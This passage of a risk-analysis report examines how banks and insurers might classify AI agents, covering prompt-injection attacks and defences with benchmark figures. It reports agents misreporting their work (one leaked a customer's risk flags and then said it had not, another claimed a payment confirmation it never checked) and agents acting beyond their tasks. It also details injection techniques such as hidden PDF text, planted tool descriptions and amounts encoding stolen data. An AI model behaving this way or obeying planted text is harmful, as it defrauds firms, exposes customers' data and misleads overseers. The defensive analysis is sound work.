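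A more useful test is whether any person or system acts on the record without checking it independently. The field works as an outbound action if the account-opening system acts on "accept" automatically, but as a recommendation if an employee examines the passport again before opening the account. The OCC's examples follow a similar distinction. Summarising documents for a credit memo is only in Tier 3, where a person must review the output before anyone uses it.

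To apply this line, the reviewer has to find out who reads the record, which may depend on systems other than the agent. Suppose the onboarding record also has a free-text field for reasons, and another program copies those reasons into rejection letters. An attacker could tell the agent to write another applicant's income in that field and then wait for his own rejection letter. The agent would then have a way to send data outside, even though it wouldn't appear in any list of the agent's tools.

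A planted instruction can also have effects outside the firm when people act on the agent's output. EFR's list includes a market-analysis agent that a competitor misleads with hidden prompts. If managers use the agent's report to set prices, the competitor can influence those prices even though the agent has no tool that changes anything. This is slower and less reliable than the attack by the fraudster who gets an account overnight.

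### Sensitive access and outbound action: the payment-run agent

No outsider can plant text in the payment-run agent's files, so the path to harm starts with an ordinary mistake:

1. An employee exports the month's supplier invoices from a new accounting program, which lists amounts in cents. The old program listed them in euros.
2. The agent reads 124000 as 124,000 euros instead of 1,240.
3. It finds the supplier's account in the internal records and sends the money.
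4. It does the same for every other invoice in the file.

Most honest suppliers would return the excess, but one close to bankruptcy might not be able to. The agent can also leak data by trying to be helpful. If it pays a doctor's invoice and copies the description into the payment reference, the patient's name and treatment appear on the recipient's bank statement.

Conventional software can also misread a file of amounts in cents, but a programmer can test a fixed rule on sample files and expect the same result each time. A language model may read 200 files correctly and misread the next one.

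Meta's example for this pair is a programming agent that writes and runs code on a company's internal systems, including some that serve customers. Meta would let it work with little human intervention if software filters everything it reads by who wrote it. Crowell & Moring's table puts AI assistance with changes to internal code or data access in Tier 2, "High", and general coding help in Tier 4. The firm also cites a May 2026 advisory in which New York's financial regulator says secure practice may include extra testing and human oversight of AI-written code before it goes into production. For a bank, the regulator's caution makes more sense than Meta's example, because a faulty change can stop customers' payments even if the agent read only text from trustworthy authors.

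**Employees as attackers.** An accounts clerk may be able to edit supplier files but not release payments. Firms separate these duties so that no single employee can pay himself. If the clerk writes an instruction in a file and the payment-run agent obeys it, the separation has failed. Yet the clerk's text doesn't count as untrusted input if the bank defines that as text from outsiders. Meta's example of reading only trusted authors suggests the same definition. A bank could close this gap by treating text as untrusted whenever its author isn't authorized to approve the action the agent can take. The payment-run agent would then fail the two-property test, because clerks without payment authority write some of the files it reads.

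### How agents handle data when nobody attacks them

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on routine work with no attacker. Researchers from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea wrote its 12 tasks, such as sending welcome emails to new employees, processing a refund and booking a flight. The task material contained passwords, internal notes and personal data that the agents should not pass on.

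Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each of three unnamed models, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and graded the agents' logs against yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether an email contained a certain password. People checked a tenth of the logs, and their grades matched the model's on more than 95% of the criteria in both institutes' runs.

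The table gives the share of runs in which an agent met every safety criterion that applied.

| Tasks and test environment | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | 51.7% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | 56.7% | 98.3% | 47.5% |
| Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | 46.4% | 60.0% | 36.5% |
| Korea's tasks, run by Korea | 40.0% | 52.9% | 38.0% |

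Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully safe and fully correct. Missing a single criterion was enough to fail a run, so a failure was not necessarily serious, and the agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in every group of runs. Model B's results also depended heavily on the task. A bank that had tested it only on Singapore's tasks would have concluded that its data handling was almost perfect.

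Agents often did tasks correctly but not safely. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two models met every criterion for doing this task correctly, but neither had a fully safe run.

Unlike the payment-run agent, the customer-service agents have all three properties, because they read messages from a customer, who is an outsider, even though the customer plants no instructions. A closer match is the agent that copies a software configuration from a private store to a public one, where the private files contain access keys and server addresses. Two models completed this task perfectly by the correctness criteria, but across all three models, at most 10% of runs met every safety criterion.

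Several failures would be serious in a bank:

- An agent handling a refund recognised that it must not tell the customer about the risk flags on her file. It then sent her the flags and reported that it had not revealed them. In a money-laundering case, the same mistake could warn a suspect.
- An agent booking a flight clicked "Pay", didn't check the next page, and claimed to see a message confirming the payment. It then entered the flights in a calendar. A payment-run agent that did this could record a supplier as paid who had received nothing.
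- Agents sending handover emails guessed a new employee's address instead of looking it up. Baek and colleagues list eight wrong guesses, most of them at a domain that the employer didn't use and that might belong to someone else.

The rates don't predict how often a bank's agent would leak data. Baek and colleagues deliberately put sensitive material where the agents would come across it, and a bank could block its agent's access to much of that material. The two institutes also got different scores from the same models on the same tasks, so the figures depend partly on the test environment. But the results are strong evidence against treating an agent as safe just because nobody can plant text in its input.

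In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which agents accessed outside systems that were not part of their tasks, without an attacker telling them to. Crowell & Moring suggests that banks consider whether they can compare logs of an agent's actions with what it was permitted to do. The comparison could reveal that an agent had left its task for any reason, but only after the fact.

### What a pass under the combination test covers

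Defenders of Meta's rule can reply that it was never a complete risk assessment. It is meant only to prevent "the highest impact consequences of prompt injection", not mistakes or excessive privileges. This fully answers the complaint about the payment-run agent, whose errors need no injection. It is a weaker answer for the other two agents, because planted text causes the harm in both cases. A bank may consider opening an account for a money launderer a high-impact consequence.

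| Harm | Does the combination test catch it? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes an agent leak customer data or pay an attacker | Yes | Consequence tiers catch the impact, but not who can write to the agent |
| Planted text makes an agent send false promises | Only if the bank's outgoing email counts as a sensitive system | A review of what the agent may state in the bank's name |
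| Planted text makes an agent record a wrong decision | Only if the record counts as an outbound action | Tracing which people and systems act on the record |
| An employee plants text to get round the separation of duties | Not if only outsiders' text counts as untrusted | Checking whether each author may approve the agent's actions |
| An agent misdirects money or exposes data by mistake | No | Consequence tiers and tests on ordinary tasks |

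The three pairs also differ in how much protection they give. Removing sensitive access or outbound action limits what an agent can do, whether the cause is an attacker or a mistake. Removing untrusted input eliminates one cause of harm but doesn't limit what the agent can do. A bank that has the choice should therefore remove a permission rather than rely on clean input. The payment-run agent needs both permissions to do its job, which is a good reason to keep it in the OCC's top tier even though it passes the three-property test.

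It is harder to say how much each pair matters in practice, because the public evidence consists mostly of demonstrations and tests. Banks already record operational losses under headings such as external fraud and processing errors. To compare the pairs, they would also have to record which of the three properties the agent had, whether someone had planted text, and whether the agent did the damage itself or another system acted on its output. Near misses belong in the same records, because an employee who happens to notice one wrong payment in time may miss the next.

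Incident counts would be misleading without counts of the work done. Suppose several banks report 30 misdirected transfers by payment agents and 5 fraudulent accounts that onboarding agents approved because of planted text. If the payment agents made 10 million transfers and the onboarding agents handled 20,000 applications, the rates are 3 per million transfers and 250 per million applications. The banks would also need the loss from each incident, because one misdirected transfer can cost more than all five accounts.

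## Do filters and better-trained models lower an agent's class?

An insurer that can't remove any of the claims agent's three properties can still make injections fail more often. It can scan claimants' PDFs for planted instructions, or choose a model trained to ignore them. Both only partly reduce the risk, because the agent still reads outsiders' text, opens medical records and pays claims.

Risk managers usually treat such controls as lowering risk. A bank counts the losses its card-fraud software prevents, even though the software misses some thefts and thieves keep trying. On this view, an agent that follows 1 in 500 injected instructions is plainly less risky than one that follows half of them. If both get the same class, an insurer has less reason to pay for the better model.

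An agent with all three properties fails Meta's rule no matter how good its filter is. The reasoning is that an attacker who fails can reword the instruction and try again, and may need to succeed only once. The comparison with card fraud is also imperfect, because banks see their fraud losses every month and can adjust, whereas an insurer might not notice a leak of medical records and could not undo it.

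### How the defences work

An input filter applies fixed rules to text before the model receives it, such as deleting white text from a PDF or rejecting files that contain a known attack phrase. These rules catch only the tricks their writers thought of. In 2025 a researcher hid a command in an email in white letters of size zero, and Google's Gemini added a false security warning to its summary. An attacker could instead use grey letters, or put a visible command somewhere in a 20-page email. Gartner analyst Dennis Xu called the ways of planting instructions "infinite" in IT Brew's *In summary* (2025).

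An injection detector is usually a second model that estimates how likely a text is to be an attack. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinVault*, a security test for financial agents, define a detector as a function D that gives an input x, together with the conversation so far h, a score between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if

**D(x, h) ≥ θ**

where θ is a threshold that the firm chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more honest customers. Yang and colleagues tried three general safety models as detectors:

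| Detector | Attacks flagged | Honest requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged honest requests more often than attacks. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and 10 of them contain planted instructions. At its measured rates, LLaMA Guard 4 would catch about 6 of the 10 and hold up almost 3,000 honest claims. A detector built for injections may do better, but insurance is a hard case because honest claimants, like attackers, often plead urgency or ask for an exception.

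Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this with an attacking model called GPT-Red. GPT-Red and several defending models learn together by trial and error. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and still finishes its original task. If defenders didn't have to finish the task, they could earn the full reward by refusing everything. The attacks include fraudulent payment instructions, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

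This training has measurable effects. GPT-Red found a trick that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. Training makes a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it doesn't add a rule that the model can't break, and an attacker may find wording unlike anything in the training.

### DecodingTrust-Agent's finance tasks

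In 2025, researchers found that most published defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Since then, testers have measured how often attacks succeed against whole agents with working tools, including agents that do financial work.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built simulated versions of services such as PayPal and Gmail in which agents can do real-looking damage. The finance part, published in May 2026, has 600 tasks from brokerage and wealth management:

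- 200 benign tasks, such as buying shares or reviewing a portfolio;
- 200 tasks in which the user is malicious and wants the agent to commit an offence, such as manipulating a share price;
- 200 tasks in which the user is honest but an attacker has planted instructions in the agent's environment, for example on a web page or in the description of a tool.

Software then checked the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the attacker had succeeded. The table gives the results by model and by framework, the software that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls.

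| Framework | Model | Benign tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded, malicious environment | Attacks that succeeded, malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 96.6% | 35.9% | 30.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 97.7% | 40.4% | 51.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 12.8% | 33.6% | 37.8% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.9% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
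| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1% | 60.0% | 22.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 96.5% | 15.5% | 11.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 34.9% | 18.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 26.2% | 26.0% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.4% | 54.8% | 68.0% |

The choice of model strongly affects how often planted instructions succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro do the ordinary work about equally well, but planted instructions succeeded 0.6% of the time against Claude and 60% of the time against Gemini. A model too weak to do its job can still be dangerous. GPT-OSS-120B failed most of the benign tasks yet carried out a third of the planted instructions, because placing one wrong trade takes less skill than reviewing a portfolio.

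The attack success rate also depends on the framework. Malicious users succeeded against GPT-5.2 about twice as often in OpenAI's framework as in OpenClaw, so a bank can't apply a rate measured in one framework to the same model in another.

The attack success rates for a malicious environment combine attackers with very different access. For GPT models in OpenAI's framework, planted instructions succeeded 1–4% of the time when they appeared only in ordinary content, and 47–55% of the time when they appeared in tool descriptions, which tell the model how to use each tool. A claimant can plant instructions in a PDF but can't normally edit the description of the insurer's payment tool. An insurer that quoted GPT-5.4's combined rate of 35.9% for its claims agent would probably overstate the danger from claimants and understate the danger from a compromised software supplier.

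Attacks worked best when they changed a detail of something the agent was about to do anyway. Across nine combinations of model and framework, attempts to inflate the size of a trade succeeded 40.7% of the time on average, compared with 3.2% for attempts to sell the whole portfolio and send the money away. This suggests that an attacker targeting the claims agent would be more likely to succeed by raising the amount of a genuine claim than by asking for an unrelated transfer.

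Chen and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the attacker did not fully achieve his goal, even if the agent had already done harm. In OpenAI's framework, GPT-5.4 resisted 139 of the attacks by malicious users, but in 38.1% of those cases it took harmful actions before it stopped, averaging 3.1 irreversible actions per case. One GPT-5.2 agent made six trades in a scheme to inflate a share price before it halted with a safety disclaimer, and a bank would still have to deal with those trades.

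*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test by government AI institutes, fails an agent that carries out even part of a planted instruction. It also fails an agent that refuses the honest user's task, which prevents a useless agent from looking secure.

Chen and colleagues developed their attacks against GPT-5.1, with at most ten rounds of improvement, and then replayed them against the other agents. A real attacker could adapt to the target agent and might do better. But the test contains only attacks that had already worked on GPT-5.1, so the rates are not those of an average attack. This selection makes a large difference. When Chen and colleagues stated the malicious users' goals openly, eight of nine combinations refused every request, so a bank that tested any of those eight only with such requests would have found no failures.

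### FinVault

Yang and colleagues' January 2026 test covers insurance as well as banking. Its 31 scenarios contain 107 vulnerabilities, such as a way to get a fraudulent application approved. The researchers attacked each vulnerability with eight techniques, including role-playing and false claims of authority, for a total of 856 attacks. All the attacks came through the user's requests, so the results apply more directly to attacks by a customer in a chat window than to attacks through instructions hidden in a document.

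Attack success rates ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max. Several models were weakest in insurance, where 65.2% of attacks on Qwen3-Max succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because insurance work leaves more room for interpretation and exceptions, while lending decisions often follow numerical thresholds. If they are right, an insurer should not rely on results from a bank's lending agent, even one that uses the same model.

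### Developers' own figures

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, which reports that attackers succeeded against the model 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% of the time and against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time.

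OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol looks far better. Help Net Security reports that the model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests. OpenAI measured single attempts by GPT-Red, the same attacker it had used in training, while Anthropic's card reports up to 15 attempts at indirect injection from a different collection of attacks. A bank would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was safer if it compared that model's 0.05% with Opus 5's 0.2%, but that Opus 5 was safer if it compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% with Opus 5's 2.0%.

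Independent results are more useful for comparing vendors. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers a public tracker that the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Within 15 attacks, Gray Swan's testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. They compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself, though it developed some of the tests with Nvidia.

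The rate at which attacks on a model succeed also depends on the kind of work the model is doing. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated software through a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Neither setting resembles the work of an agent that reads repair invoices.

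### What repeated attempts do

An attack success rate of 1% is a "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem", as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* puts it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, it is about 95%. If the insurer buys a model that is ten times as resistant, so that p = 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same 63% chance. Better training therefore increases the number of attempts an attacker needs but doesn't make success impossible.

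Published tests with several attempts make it possible to check the formula:

| Test | Success with one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
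| Claude Sonnet 4.5, FinVault | 7.4% | 8 | 46% | 20.6% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For FinVault, the single-attempt rate is an average over the eight techniques, and the measured rate is the share of vulnerabilities that at least one technique exploited.

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and by a lot when there are many attempts, probably because successful attacks cluster. In FinVault, 63 attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, all against the same 22 vulnerabilities. More than a third of the attacks on those 22 worked, while none of the eight techniques worked on the other 85. The 7.4% average describes neither group, and an insurer with a single claims agent needs to know which group its agent resembles. Clustering can also change which model looks better. Haiku 4.5 had a lower average than Sonnet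 4.5, but attackers exploited 28 of its vulnerabilities, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4.5.

An attacker who sends the same text again may achieve nothing. *FinHarness* (2026), which tests a safety layer for financial agents, uses settings that make the model's output as repeatable as possible and runs each case once. Against an agent with such settings, sending 100 copies of one PDF would be little more effective than sending one. A test that runs each case once also gives no information about an attacker who changes the wording.

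The formula is too optimistic in assuming that an attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports a comparison of single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. In the conversations, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell for Amazon's three Nova models, so a bank can't estimate one rate from the other. These attackers were users who saw the model's answers, whereas a claimant who learns only whether the insurer paid has less information for adapting an attack.

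An attacker can also practise elsewhere. OpenAI had GPT-Red practise in a simulation before it attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting a price to $0.50. A fraudster could practise on a publicly available model and send the insurer only the PDF that worked best. He couldn't test against the insurer's exact instructions or filters, but the insurer might log only one of his hundreds of attempts.

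Finally, the formula covers only the first success, but a fraudster who finds wording that works can reuse it on other claims until somebody notices.

### Two filters in a row

Suppose an insurer puts two filters in front of the claims agent and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of attacks. If they fail on the same inputs, the second filter adds nothing and both miss 10%. The general rule is

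**P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)**

For example, if the first filter misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 40% of those, 4% get through both. The insurer can measure this combined rate only by testing the filters together, because their separate miss rates are consistent with any result from 0% to 10%.

Two detectors trained on the same public collection of attacks will probably miss some of the same attacks. A rule that deletes invisible text and a model trained to ignore planted instructions are more likely to fail on different inputs. But even against a good combination, an attacker will look for text that passes both.

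Anthropic's cards give some idea of how much safeguards around a model reduce successful attacks. In a programming test of Claude Opus 4.8 with an adaptive attacker, safeguards cut the success rate per attempt by about 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, they cut the success rate by the 200th attempt by only about 27%, from 78.6% to 57.1%. The models and tasks differ, so retries may not explain the whole gap, but an insurer shouldn't assume that a reduction measured on one attempt will hold over 200.

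### When a measured rate should count

A low success rate doesn't change what an attacker gets when an injection works, so the inherent risk and the class that rests on it should stay where they are. The insurer can record a lower residual rating next to that class if the evidence meets four conditions:

1. **A stated attacker.** The test specifies what the attacker can write, what he sees of the result, and whether he adapts. For the claims agent, he should at least be able to submit PDFs and revise them after learning the outcome.
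2. **A stated number of attempts.** The insurer reports the success rate for one attempt and for a number that a determined fraudster could afford.
3. **A stated version and settings.** These include the model, the framework and the filters. In Cisco's tests, switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut successful multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%, and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that no public benchmark or model card the researchers reviewed showed such effects.
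4. **An expiry date.** Attackers' methods improve even if the agent doesn't change, and a model update ends the result's validity early.

An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. Attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic used to test Opus 5 with its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, this limit is about 2.3%, and it applies only to scenarios like those in the test.

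A low attack success rate protects better against some harms than others. Suppose fraudsters send the insurer 1,000 poisoned claims in a year, and each success costs 2,000 euros. At a success rate of 20% the insurer loses 400,000 euros, and at 0.2% it loses 4,000, which it could reasonably treat as a cost of doing business. This reasoning holds only if something, such as a fixed limit on payments, stops a fraudster from reusing wording that succeeds. If a single success could expose thousands of medical records, the insurer should look at the chance of at least one success, which is about 86% for 1,000 independent attempts at 0.2%. The same test result could therefore support a lower residual rating for payments but not for medical data.

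The four agents also differ in how many attempts they allow.

| Agent | What an attempt costs an outsider | What a low attack success rate could support |
|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | A policy and a plausible claim | A lower residual rating for wrong payments, less so for leaked records |
| Onboarding agent | An application, possibly under an invented name | A lower residual rating, if the test covered false "accept" decisions |
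| Payment-run agent | Outsiders can't plant text | Nothing, because its main danger is misread files |
| Public-enquiries agent | An email | Little, because attempts are almost free |

The insurer can use the residual rating to compare vendors or decide which agent to improve first, but it should not use it to decide how often to repeat the test. If a good result led to less testing, the insurer would keep relying on the old rate while attackers worked on new wording.

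## Do limits, separation and human approval lower an agent's class?

Besides using filters and better-trained models, an insurer can add controls around the model. It can keep claimants' text away from the part of the agent that makes payments, cap what the agent can pay out, or have someone check each payment before it goes out.

Keeping untrusted text away from the agent removes one of the three properties, so it can change the result of the combination test. A payment limit leaves all three in place but makes the worst outcome less severe, so it can affect the class under any method that classifies by consequence. Human approval doesn't change what the agent can reach or how much it can pay. Its value depends on how many bad payments the approver stops, so it should be counted in the residual risk, as filters are.

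### Splitting the work

The simplest design uses two models. The first has no tools. It reads the claimant's documents and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the date of the damage, a repair code and an amount. The second has the payment tool and receives only the form. Willison proposed a version of this design, called "dual LLM", in 2023.

Ordinary software has to check the form, because a reader compromised by prompt injection could write anything in it. A field that accepts only a date or one of 40 repair codes can't hold an instruction, but a free-text field such as "description of damage" would pass the attacker's text to the model that makes payments. The medical records need the same treatment.

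In the combination test, the reading session then has untrusted input and sensitive access, while the paying session has sensitive access and outbound action. The claimant still wrote the amount on the form, but he can now choose only a number, whereas before he could tell the agent what to do. It seems fair to treat the paying session as free of untrusted input as long as every field is that narrow, though a strict reviewer may object.

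### Tracking where data came from

A fixed form suits claims that all look alike. For more varied work, CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, track the origin of each piece of data and use it to decide which actions an agent may take. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe Prudentia, which a team mostly from Microsoft built on top of FIDES. It works like this:

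1. Software labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted.
2. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable. The planner, the model that chooses the agent's next step, sees the variable's name but not its contents.
3. If the task needs a fact from the text, the planner can pass the variable to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. The answer goes into another untrusted variable.
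4. Before each tool call, a fixed program checks the labels. For a consequential action such as a payment, the decision to act must rest on trusted data alone, and so must every detail of the call that the firm has marked as needing trust.
5. If the call fails the check, the software blocks it or asks a person.

When the agent derives a new piece of data z from x and y, its label is

**ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)**

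where ⊔ picks the stricter of the two labels. Anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data is therefore untrusted. A second label records who may read the data, so the software can stop the agent from sending a medical record to someone with no right to see it.

Sometimes the planner has to read the hidden text. Its whole context is then untrusted, and a person must approve every consequential action. The planner can instead ask a person to endorse the text, which means declaring it trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Prudentia, unlike FIDES, gives its planner the labels and rules in advance, so the planner can look for a plan that needs neither endorsement nor approval.

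Kolluri and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. The table shows how many tasks agents running OpenAI's o3-mini model completed without any human approval.

| Design | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels and policy checks | 35.5% |
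| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

When people could approve as many actions as necessary, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES with another model, o4-mini (73.2% against 75.7%), but needed about half as many approvals.

On WASP, a test of agents that use copies of GitLab and Reddit in a browser, planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. It never diverted Prudentia, which also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every comparison. But the legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post. Unlike settling an insurance claim, neither requires the agent to read what strangers wrote.

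### What still gets through

Suppose the insurer runs the claims agent on Prudentia. The payee's account is trusted because it comes from the policy record, but the amount is untrusted because it comes from the claimant's PDF. If the insurer requires a trusted amount, a person will have to approve every claim. If the insurer accepts an untrusted amount, a sentence planted in the PDF can make the quarantined model report 1,950 euros for a repair that cost 150, and the payment will still pass every check.

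The attacker can now do much less than before. He can't redirect the money to a stranger's account or make the agent open other files. He could have got the same result by forging the invoice, a fraud that insurers already know how to investigate. But with the planted sentence, he can also tell the model to ignore signs that the invoice is false.

Even a permitted number can leak data. A payment between 0.01 and 2,000 euros can take 200,000 different values, more than enough to encode a diagnosis code. If the quarantined model could see another patient's records, an attacker could have it hide that patient's diagnosis in the amount of his own payout. The insurer can prevent this by giving the model only the documents for the claim it is processing.

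Endorsement is riskier because a handler who opens the poisoned PDF sees an ordinary invoice and can't see the white text hidden in it. If she endorses the file, the planner treats the hidden text as trusted, and the protection is gone for the rest of that task.

Prudentia's guarantee also assumes that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy and that somebody has labelled the data correctly. It doesn't cover cases where the model misunderstands the task.

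*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) retested CaMeL and a newer separation design, Twin Agent, on four benchmarks. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% / 86.0% | 0.2% / 42.5% | 0.7% / 51.4% |
| AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) | 53.7% / 68.3% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 13.3% |
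| ASB | 46.8% / 77.8% | 19.0% / 44.8% | 39.3% / 43.5% |
| DTap | 38.7% / 80.7% | 28.4% / 68.7% | 20.5% / 62.5% |

On AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plan as it learns more, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed no tasks. On DTap it completed most tasks, but almost three-quarters as many attacks succeeded as with no defence. DTap's attackers can plant instructions in tool descriptions, which separation designs usually treat as safe, and this may explain much of the difference. Du and colleagues were promoting a rival design and did not test Prudentia, but their results give a firm good reason to test a separation design on its own tasks before relying on it.

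### Capping the loss

EFR suggests putting a policy engine, a program with fixed rules, in front of a bank's refund tool. The engine blocks any refund that changes the payee's account number or exceeds a set amount. Only an agent whose own identity holds the entitlement "refund:write" may call the tool, and the bank logs every attempt and raises an alert. The language model has no part in the check, so an attacker can't get an exception by manipulating the model.

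EFR doesn't suggest a daily limit, but adding one would cap the number of refunds as well as their size. With a limit of 500 euros per refund and 40 refunds per day, the bank can lose at most 20,000 euros for each day that nobody notices the problem.

This holds only if one counter covers all agents and all accounts. If five copies of the agent each have their own counter, the combined limit is 100,000 euros. If the bank counts refunds per customer, an attacker with 100 accounts can take 2 million. A counter that resets at midnight allows 80 refunds within a few minutes, 40 just before midnight and 40 just after, so a rolling 24-hour window is safer. The counter also has to reserve each refund before the money moves, or several simultaneous requests could all pass when the count is at 39.

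The fixed payee matters as much as the amount. If refunds can go only to the account the customer paid from, a thief has to be a customer or control a customer's account, which makes him easier to find. But EFR's rule covers only calls to the refund tool. If the agent can also update customers' details, an attacker could have it change the stored account, then request an ordinary refund. To prevent this, the bank would have to remove the agent's permission to update details or block refunds for some days after a change.

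Caps can delay honest refunds. The 41st customer of the day has to wait for an employee, and an attacker who can't steal much could still use up the limit to block other customers' refunds. A money cap also doesn't protect confidentiality, and one leaked file may do more harm than 40 bad refunds. To reduce the risk of leaks, the firm needs separate limits, such as access to one customer's file per task and a fixed reference line on payments.

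A limit should count towards a lower consequence tier only if it is enforced by a system that the agent can't change. The model may not follow a limit written in the agent's instructions, and a planted sentence may override it.

### Limits that build up over a task

A series of permitted actions can add up to harm. Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service again and again. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline. Their system RATION, released in October 2026, therefore keeps running totals over a task.

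Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum of 200 dollars per transfer or a maximum of three emails in total. It also matches the request to a category of past tasks. The category determines which tools the agent may use and how many tool calls, changes and tokens are normal. By default, counts up to the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks are normal.

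During the task, a fixed program checks each tool call. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the allowed list. When the agent's activity exceeds a threshold for normal use, the program only holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half, for example from 8 changes to 12, then 18, then 27. An agent that keeps trying can get past these thresholds, so only the explicit limits cap the damage.

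RATION cut the share of attacks that succeeded on DTap from 38.7% to 16.5%, and to at most 1.4% on the other three benchmarks. Without attacks, agents using RATION completed 80.4% of DTap tasks, compared with 80.7% for undefended agents. On AgentDyn, explicit limits on single actions reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%, and explicit running totals reduced them further to 9.1%. The tool list and activity thresholds accounted for the rest of the reduction.

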